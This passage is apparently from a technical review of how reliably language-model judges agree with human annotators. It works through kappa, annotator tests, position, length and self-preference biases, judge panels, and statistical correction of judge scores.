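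### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest recent comparison is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 model judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements, including repeated runs. The newest judges date from March 2026. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with people's votes on open-ended answers
- JudgeBench, with pairs in which one answer is objectively correct
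- RewardBench, with pairs that have a designated better response

On MT-Bench, the judges' exact match with the human label was 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They put chance agreement at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (first, second and tie).

That explanation does not fit the formula for kappa. If chance agreement is one third, an exact match of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.78. With only two balanced labels, chance agreement is one half and kappa is 0.70. Both values are well above the 0.48 that the researchers pair with 85% agreement.

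A more likely explanation is that the two measures cover different items. The paper's exact match leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but its kappa does not. A kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third implies an agreement rate of about 65%, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted.

In an invented example, people prefer the first response in 400 of 1,000 comparisons, prefer the second in 400, and call 200 a tie. The judge never declares a tie and picks each side half the time. It agrees with people on 85% of the 800 comparisons that have a winner, so its exact match without ties is 0.85. With ties included, it agrees on 680 of the 1,000 comparisons. Chance agreement is 0.40, so kappa is 0.47. That is 38 points below the exact match without ties, about the average gap that Norman and colleagues measured.

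The other two benchmarks support this explanation because every pair in them has a winner. With two balanced labels, kappa should equal 2 × (exact match) − 1. The last two columns show this prediction and the actual average over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Exact match | Kappa | Average kappa | Kappa predicted from average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
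| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The prediction is nearly right for JudgeBench and RewardBench but far too high for MT-Bench. People could vote for a tie on MT-Bench, so ties probably account for most of the unexplained gap there.

Reporting kappa is still good practice, but 0.44 should be compared with the kappa between two people, not with a perfect score of 1. The agreement rates Zheng and colleagues found between two people, 63% and 67%, correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51 if chance agreement is one third. So the average judge in 2026 agreed with people on MT-Bench about as well as people agreed with one another.

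### Agreement about taste and about correctness

A judge's score on one kind of benchmark poorly predicts its score on the other. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Some of these differences in rank are noise, because the MT-Bench scores are so close together that a difference of 0.03 can move a judge ten places.

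Three generations of OpenAI models show the contrast more clearly:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (human preference) | Kappa on JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 |

These models became much better at recognising correct answers in two years, but their agreement with people's preferences hardly changed. The larger judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained showed the same contrast. Disagreement between people probably explains much of it. Once a judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, making it more capable cannot raise agreement much.

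Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning wherever they could, to keep the comparison fair and the verdicts short. Reasoning helps most with mathematics and other problems with definite answers, so the JudgeBench figures probably understate what the newer judges can do. Allowing full reasoning might change the MT-Bench figures less.

Developers should test a preference judge on human preferences from the kind of task it will label. A high score for spotting wrong answers is useful for mathematics prompts, but it is weak evidence that the judge will pick the story most readers prefer.

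### How agreement varies with the task

Agreement also depends on what people have to judge and how well they are trained to do it. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 model judges graded answers from question-answering systems. Each judge had a reference answer and gave full, partial or no credit. Three professionals with relevant expertise graded the same 1,994 answers, after a pilot round in which they had to reach 80% accuracy.

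In the study by Raina and colleagues, law students had the harder task of reading GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and rating each step from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it was compared with the court's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same task.

Persuasiveness is even more subjective. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person saw ten of the 50 pairs and could not declare a tie. The model judge was GPT-5-mini.

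In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that can run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two models and nine people scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Grading against a reference answer | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa up to 0.81 |
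| Raina and colleagues | Rating legal analysis | Krippendorff's alpha 0.09 | Correlation with the average rating 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Choosing the more persuasive argument | 56% between two people | 72% with the majority |
| Tiwari | Scoring short answers | Correlation 0.97 | Correlation 0.28 and 0.34 |

The rows use different measures, so they cannot be ranked against one another. But each row shows how well people agreed on the task the judges did.

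A reference answer makes judging much easier. Han and colleagues placed 27 of the 54 judges in their top tier, which required an average kappa with the professionals no more than one standard deviation below the professionals' average kappa with one another. Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, had the highest kappa, although it had the lowest of the 21 judges on JudgeBench. It evidently could compare an answer with a reference but often could not tell which of two answers was correct without one. The boundary of the top tier is rough because three professionals form only three pairs from which to estimate the standard deviation.

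Han and colleagues also explain why a high correlation is not enough. In their hypothetical example, a judge scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores because it orders the answers well, but its kappa is only 0.45. The low scores matter when a developer uses them directly, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to publish. They matter less for preference pairs, because lowering both responses' scores equally doesn't change which one wins.

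The legal results look poor for the judges, and Raina and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. However, the students' ratings were so inconsistent that even an ideal judge would not have matched them closely. An alpha of 0.09 gives the average of three students a reliability of about 0.23, by a standard formula for averaging noisy ratings. The highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with that average is the square root of 0.23, or about 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.33. The judges may agree more because they share a bias, as the researchers suspect, or simply because their ratings are less noisy than the students', and these data are not enough to tell which.

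Disagreement between people can't explain the errors of the small judges that Tiwari tested, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly. Both judges were very consistent. When they scored the same answer three times, Llama gave identical scores for 97% of answers and Qwen for 92%. But Llama scored answers 23 points higher than people did on average, and Qwen about 10 points higher. The study is weak evidence about current judges, since both models are old and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2. The correlation of 0.97 between people is also unusually high for scores on a 100-point scale.

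In the persuasion study, the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while two individuals agreed with each other 56% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable. A majority is easier to match than an individual, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

A rough calculation makes the two comparable. If people split 67 to 33 on every pair, two of them would agree about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), and a typical person would side with the majority about 67% of the time. The judge's 72% is only slightly higher, a difference of two or three pairs out of 50.

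### The alternative annotator test

A developer has to decide whether a judge is good enough to replace people, and no fixed value of kappa can settle that for every task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual annotators instead. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

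1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Items on which they did equally well count towards both.
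3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper. The judge "wins" against this person if the result is statistically significant.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and one annotator do equally well on 70 of 100 items, the judge does better on 14 and the annotator on 16. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.84 and $\rho^h$ is 0.86, so the judge is slightly worse. The judge still wins with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, where the p-value is about 0.01 before the correction, but not with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where it is about 0.08. The result can therefore depend on $\varepsilon$, the amount of accuracy the developer is willing to give up for a cheaper label, and it is best to choose $\varepsilon$ before looking at the data.

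Calderon and colleagues tested six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. This result is fairly easy to achieve, because many combinations of model and prompt were tried on each dataset.

They also recommend averaging $\rho^f$ over all annotators to compare judges. In the persuasion study, Bamberger and colleagues report an average of 0.84, so GPT-5-mini matched or beat the person set aside 84% of the time. But that includes every case where the judge and the person chose the same argument, which probably happened roughly 60% of the time, based on the figures above. If so, the person would have matched or beaten the judge about three quarters of the time on the same measure.

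The test is hard to apply to most preference data because it requires the same people to label every item. Preference datasets often come from thousands of annotators who each see a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and takes a few human labels for each, say three. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, the judge passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. About 100 items are often enough.

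Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). When the researchers counted only the best of several prompts for each combination, the figure rose to 47%. Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. In many passing cases, adding the judge increased agreement within the group.

They advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. When agreement is very low, a judge that guesses at random could pass, given enough items. If three people have an alpha of 0.12, replacing one with a random judge leaves real agreement in only one of the three pairs, so alpha falls to about 0.04. That drop of 0.08 is smaller than the permitted loss of 0.09, a tenth of the human disagreement of 0.88. At an alpha of 0.2, the drop would be 0.13 and the permitted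 loss 0.08, so the random judge would fail.

The argument pairs in the persuasion study had an alpha of 0.118. Bamberger and colleagues used the older test, but the same problem limits their result. Doing as well as a typical person is not much of an achievement when people hardly agree with one another.

A judge can also pass while consistently disagreeing with a minority of annotators, because both tests compare it with the whole group. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators whose views matter.

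### What are human labels worth?

People disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because they make careless or arbitrary choices, so no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose each pair on MT-Bench has one response that most people prefer, and each person picks it with the same probability. To produce 81% agreement between two people, that probability has to be about 0.89. A judge that always picked the more popular response would then agree with a random person 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is between the 81% for a typical person and the 89% for this ideal judge. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another because its choices are less noisy, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

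Some human choices were not firm. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent argument may have swayed them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position* and argue that some recorded choices do not reflect a preference at all. They draw on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. These answers are known as non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot that depends on the wording of the question or on whatever comes to mind first. People may also understand a criterion such as "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

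They looked for signs of this in two public datasets where people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, scores for similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. Those requests were less alike, so some of the differences were probably justified. But one person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

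Such errors may not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. A simpler explanation may be that selecting consistent annotators just selects harsh ones, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

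Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency, but the researchers reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the request. They also argue that better statistical models of noise would not be enough, because a non-attitude contains no information about values while a preference formed on the spot contains some, so a developer should treat the two differently. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

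Both datasets contain scores, which are probably less stable than choices between two responses. A person might score two responses 60 and 80 one day and 40 and 60 the next, yet prefer the same one both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between responses that clearly differ in quality are likely to reflect real preferences. Their argument applies most strongly to value-laden questions, such as whether a response about politics is neutral.

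A developer can measure how consistent annotators are by showing them a small number of comparisons twice, some time apart and with the two responses in the opposite order. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time is doing well if they repeat their choices only 80% of the time, but it falls well short if they repeat them 98% of the time. Most widely used preference datasets contain no such repeats.

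### Single verdicts and model rankings

A judge can disagree with people on many individual items and still rank models in the same order. Zheng and colleagues found that the average win rates of six models on MT-Bench were very similar whether GPT-4 or people judged, although the two agreed on only 66% of items when ties were counted.

This works because unrelated errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and a judge reverses 20% of their verdicts at random. The judge's win rate for A will be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Model A is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The developer therefore needs about 270 comparisons, rather than about 100, to establish with 95% confidence that A's win rate differs from 50%.

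In the legal study, too, model judges agreed with people more closely on rankings than on individual items. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write its analyses under three conditions: with no guidance on how to reason, with step-by-step instructions from a legal expert, and with the court's official guide. Students and model judges both gave the highest ratings to analyses written with the expert's instructions and the lowest to those written with no guidance. The gap in average comprehensiveness between these two conditions was 0.50 points for the students and 0.52 for the model judges, despite the low correlations on individual ratings. But three conditions have only six possible orders, so a judge ranking them at random would match the students' order one time in six.

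Agreement on single items also depends on which models the developer compares. In the MT-Bench data, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100% of items when one model was much better, but only about 70% when the two were close. A judge tested on very unequal models will therefore look more accurate than it will be at choosing between two versions of the same model.

A judge's rankings are reliable only if its errors do not favour one model. If people prefer model A to model B in 48% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them on 95% of items but all its errors favour A, the judge will prefer A in 53%. It will then wrongly rank A above B, even though its agreement rate with people is higher than any that people reached with one another on MT-Bench.

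## What systematic errors do model judges make?

Researchers have mostly studied four systematic errors in model judges. Unlike random errors, these do not cancel out over many comparisons. Judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, because it is long or polished, or because they wrote it themselves. They also often accept wrong answers.

### Favouring a position

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two responses in both orders. The order can't change which response is better, so a judge that changes its verdict is wrong at least once. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

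Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges that agreed with people on MT-Bench about as well as people agree with one another. They calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from one half, so 0 means that a judge favours neither position and 0.5 means that it always picks the same one. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. At 0.192, one position wins about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the much older GPT-4o scored 0.045. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias, since Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias but gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs.

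This measure misses errors that cancel out. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 11% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 12%. Its flip rate was 24%, but its score on this measure would be only about 0.005.

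Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53% across the four judges. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

Position bias also depends on the task, so a low score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will have little bias on a new task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004 on MT-Bench, but it showed one of the clearest position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to tell a sound research design from one with a planted flaw. When Opus 4.6 got a pair right in only one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw in 92% of cases, so it could evidently find the flaw but did not reliably act on it when the order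 changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once.

### What swapping the order can fix

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge comparing models X and Y on 100 prompts can tell the responses apart on 60 and picks whichever comes first on the other 40.

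| Pairs | X first | Y first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 where the judge finds X better | X wins | X wins | X wins |
| 36 where the judge finds Y better | Y wins | Y wins | Y wins |
| 40 where the judge follows position | X wins | Y wins | Tie |
| Win rate of X | 64% | 24% | 44% |

A developer who always put X first would conclude that X is clearly better. Averaging over both orders correctly puts Y ahead on the pairs the judge can tell apart, but it doesn't show which model people prefer on the other 40. If people preferred X in 30 of those, X's true win rate would be 54%, and the averaged result would still wrongly favour Y.

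In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four older open-weight models, and the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs when the two responses swapped order. A judge that guessed at random would reverse itself on about half of all pairs, so a higher rate means that the judge is following position. Scoring the reversed pairs as ties discarded more than half of the comparisons, along with any real preference the judges had on them.

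Zarei and colleagues tried to prevent reversals by letting the judge call two summaries equal. Allowing ties alone increased inconsistency in six of eight settings, because judges switched between a preference and a tie. Ties worked better when the judge first analyzed each summary in writing on four criteria, then compared the summaries on each criterion. Allowing ties and writing the analyses first together cut inconsistency by 44 to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either change.

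The benefit is less impressive when compared with a plain forced choice, since inconsistency fell in seven of eight settings and rose in the other. The judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons, compared with 47 to 76% under forced choice. For labelling preference pairs, forcing a choice and discarding the pairs whose winner changes with the order may be better. However, nobody checked either set of verdicts against people's preferences.

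### Favouring length and polish

The evidence on length seems contradictory. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, using a single set of instructions. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the verdict was below 0.011, which suggests that length has almost no effect.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They had a language model rewrite both responses in human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, adding a surface feature to the worse response and removing it from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows these percentages for three of the features.

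| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B), a reward model | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 |

The correlation measures how closely verdicts follow length in ordinary pairs, where the longer response may be better or worse, whereas JudgeBiasBench deliberately makes the longer response the worse one and counts only verdicts that the judge had already got right. A judge could therefore show little overall preference for long responses and still fail many of JudgeBiasBench's tests. The two studies also tested different judges. Those in JudgeBiasBench date from 2025 or earlier, while those in the other study go up to 2026.

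JudgeBiasBench probably overstates the effect of bias. Shortening a good response can remove useful content, and rewriting a pair can change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the added feature. Across all 12 features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove pairs whose better response was no longer better after rewriting, and only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained. That filter could also hide some bias, because it keeps only the pairs that Gemini, a strong judge, still judged correctly.

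There is also reason to doubt the near-zero correlation. Zarei and colleagues used the same kind of measure on summaries and found an average correlation of about 0.25. Their judges included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, the same models whose correlations on MT-Bench were only 0.010 and 0.002. Extra words in a summary often add facts, which may explain part of the difference. But people's votes on MT-Bench also correlate with surface features. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicted 67.4% of those votes without using the content of the answers. The choices of a judge that agrees with those voters would normally correlate with length to some extent too.

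For a cleaner test, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same harmless filler to responses and measured its effect on the verdict. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax M2 models. Length therefore seems to influence strong judges less, but it still influences them. In general, a response can win because it has features the judge favours, even if it is no better.

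### Controlling for length

Statistical length control estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its responses had been the same length as its opponent's. A simple version fits the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{X wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

where $d$ is how much longer X's response is, $b$ is the estimated effect of length and $a$ is X's advantage at equal length. Suppose the fit gives $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, and X's responses are always one unit longer. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.7)$, or 67%, and the adjusted one is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 come from a model of this kind, which also allows for the difficulty of each prompt.

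The adjustment doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. If X's responses are longer because they answer more of the question, part of the 12-point reduction removes a real advantage. The adjustment also corrects only the average win rate, so it doesn't fix individual verdicts that a developer wants to use as training labels.

Another option is to control the length of the responses themselves. Zarei and colleagues had each model rewrite its summaries until they were within 10% of a target length. Before the rewriting, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer on average. Afterwards, the longer summary won 57%, and the average difference was about one word. Some of the remaining advantage may come from length differences within the 10% margin.

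Benchmark developers can also choose pairs so that length doesn't reveal which response is better, but they can overcorrect. RewardBench limited the length of its chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that always picking the shorter response is right for 59.7% of RewardBench pairs, so a judge that favours short answers would look better than it is.

### Favouring the judge's own text

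A judge that gives its own responses a high win rate may be biased, or its responses may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two by subtracting a "gold" win rate, which comes from the majority verdict of three other models:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{win rate from the judge itself} - \text{gold win rate}$$

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses, which was fair because neutral judges preferred them slightly more often. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the neutral judges' gold verdicts gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts alone would make Qwen appear to favour itself by 2.3 points. With 500 prompts, differences of about two points could easily be chance. The gold verdicts are also imperfect, and agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs.

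On this measure, small models have by far the largest bias. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. However, a judge that picks at random also gets a high score if its own responses are bad. If its responses should win 8% of comparisons, a judge that guesses will pick them 50% of the time, and its apparent self-preference will be 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They take pairs in which the judge's own answer is the worse one and replace it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge picks its own losing answer 40% of the time and the other model's losing answer 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference counts as self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier studies, including *Beyond the Surface*, and found that it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured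 self-preference. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

The control reverses the effect of size. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, self-preference was −0.2 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 9.2 for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model. Small models mostly guessed, while larger ones did prefer their own answers when those were worse. Larger models can still have a small overall self-preference score, because they produce fewer losing answers and sometimes undervalue their good ones.

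Judges can also favour text from related models. Awuni and colleagues found that, in all four model families they compared, a judge from the same family favoured the family's responses more than other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it, since judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

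Nearly all the judges in these two studies were models from 2024 or earlier. A study with newer judges, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own work and others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's work highly.

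The simplest precaution against self-preference is to use a judge from a different family than the models it compares. Rewriting both responses in the same style also helps. When Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with a neutral model, one Llama model's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Self-preference matters less when both responses come from the model being trained, because authorship gives neither an advantage.

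### Accepting wrong answers

Judges that check one answer at a time can be far too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge the validity of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges typically recognised over 96% of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but under 25% of the feedback that the experts considered invalid.

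Ordinary accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 items, it accepts 888 of the 925 valid ones and rejects about 19 of the 75 invalid ones. Its accuracy is 91%, which is high, but below the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Only about a third of its rejections are correct.

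Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Part of its advantage may therefore come from being stricter, rather than from being better at telling valid feedback from invalid. Strictness also varies among newer models, so pass rates from different judges are not comparable. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of items as a judge, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%.

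A judge that is equally lenient towards two responses can still compare them correctly, but it may choose the wrong one if it fails to notice an error. Chen, Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. The judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the style, but changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time when people judged that the edit had changed the correct answer. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim more certain, such as removing "may".

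When a reference answer exists, giving it to the judge reduces this error, as it did when GPT-4 judged mathematics answers in early tests by Zheng and colleagues. For open-ended tasks, developers often use panels of judges.

### Why panels help less than their size suggests

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. A panel can't correct a mistake that most of its judges share.

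Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

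The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On RewardBench, which contains preference pairs, the best member was right on 95.5% and the panel on 92.7%. Finding the best judge requires labelled data, so a panel is still reasonable when a developer has none. But even a unanimous panel was wrong on 9% of sentence items, which would have been almost impossible if the judges' errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike.

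Using different companies' models doesn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, while pairs from the same family averaged about 0.44.

Repeated votes from one judge are even less independent. Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. By Kohli's formula, five votes at a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five at 0.7 are equivalent to 1.3. Rerunning a judge averages out random variation between runs, but these judges had little.

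Qwen3-1.7B judged 46.3% of pairs correctly with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It is an awkward example because it is usually wrong, so adding votes would lower its accuracy if the votes were independent. More convincing evidence of correlated errors is that predictions assuming independent votes missed the accuracy of these repeated-vote panels by a median of 8 to 9 points, while predictions that allowed for correlated errors were always within 2 points.

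Panels are more useful against faults that differ between judges. A strict judge can balance a lenient one, and mixing model families limits the effect of judges favoring outputs from their own family. A small panel is enough for this. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), going from one judge to two reduced bias the most, and going beyond three reduced it little further.

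When most judges make the same kind of mistake, changing the voting rule can help more than adding judges. In the Singapore study, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then rejected any feedback that at least four judges had rejected. This caught more of the invalid feedback, though still only 30.9%, and accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

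## How far can a few human labels correct a judge?

A few hundred human labels can correct a judge's systematic error in an average such as a win rate. But using a judge rarely cuts the number of human labels needed by more than half, because it still takes human labels to measure the part of people's preferences that the judge fails to predict. Like length adjustment, this correction fixes only averages, not individual verdicts.

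### Why a raw judge score is biased

Suppose people would approve 500 of a model's 1,000 responses. A judge approves 450 of those 500, but also 150 of the 500 that people would reject. Its raw score for the model is 0.60, while the true score is 0.50. Judging more responses doesn't remove this error, because the estimate converges to 0.60.

The judge's sensitivity is the share of responses approved by people that the judge also approves, here 0.9. Its specificity is the share of responses rejected by people that the judge also rejects, here 0.7. The same terms apply to win rates if "approve" means "prefer model A's response". Write $h$ for the true human score, $p$ for the judge's raw score, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity. The judge's approvals are a mix of correct and mistaken ones:

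$$p = q_1 h + (1-q_0)(1-h)$$

Solving for $h$ gives the correction:

$$h = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

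With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any model whose true score is below 0.75 and too low for any model above that. This shrinks the differences between models, but their order stays correct as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for all of them. These rates often differ between models, for example when the judge favours long responses or text from its own model family.

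### Misranking despite high agreement

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how badly a judge can rank models when its error rates vary. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of items, it is wrong on 15%. In the worst case, all those errors favour one model and all its errors on another model go the other way:

| | Score from people | The judge's errors | Score from the judge |
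|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 15% of items, all against A | 55% |
| Model B | 45% | 15% of items, all in favour of B | 60% |

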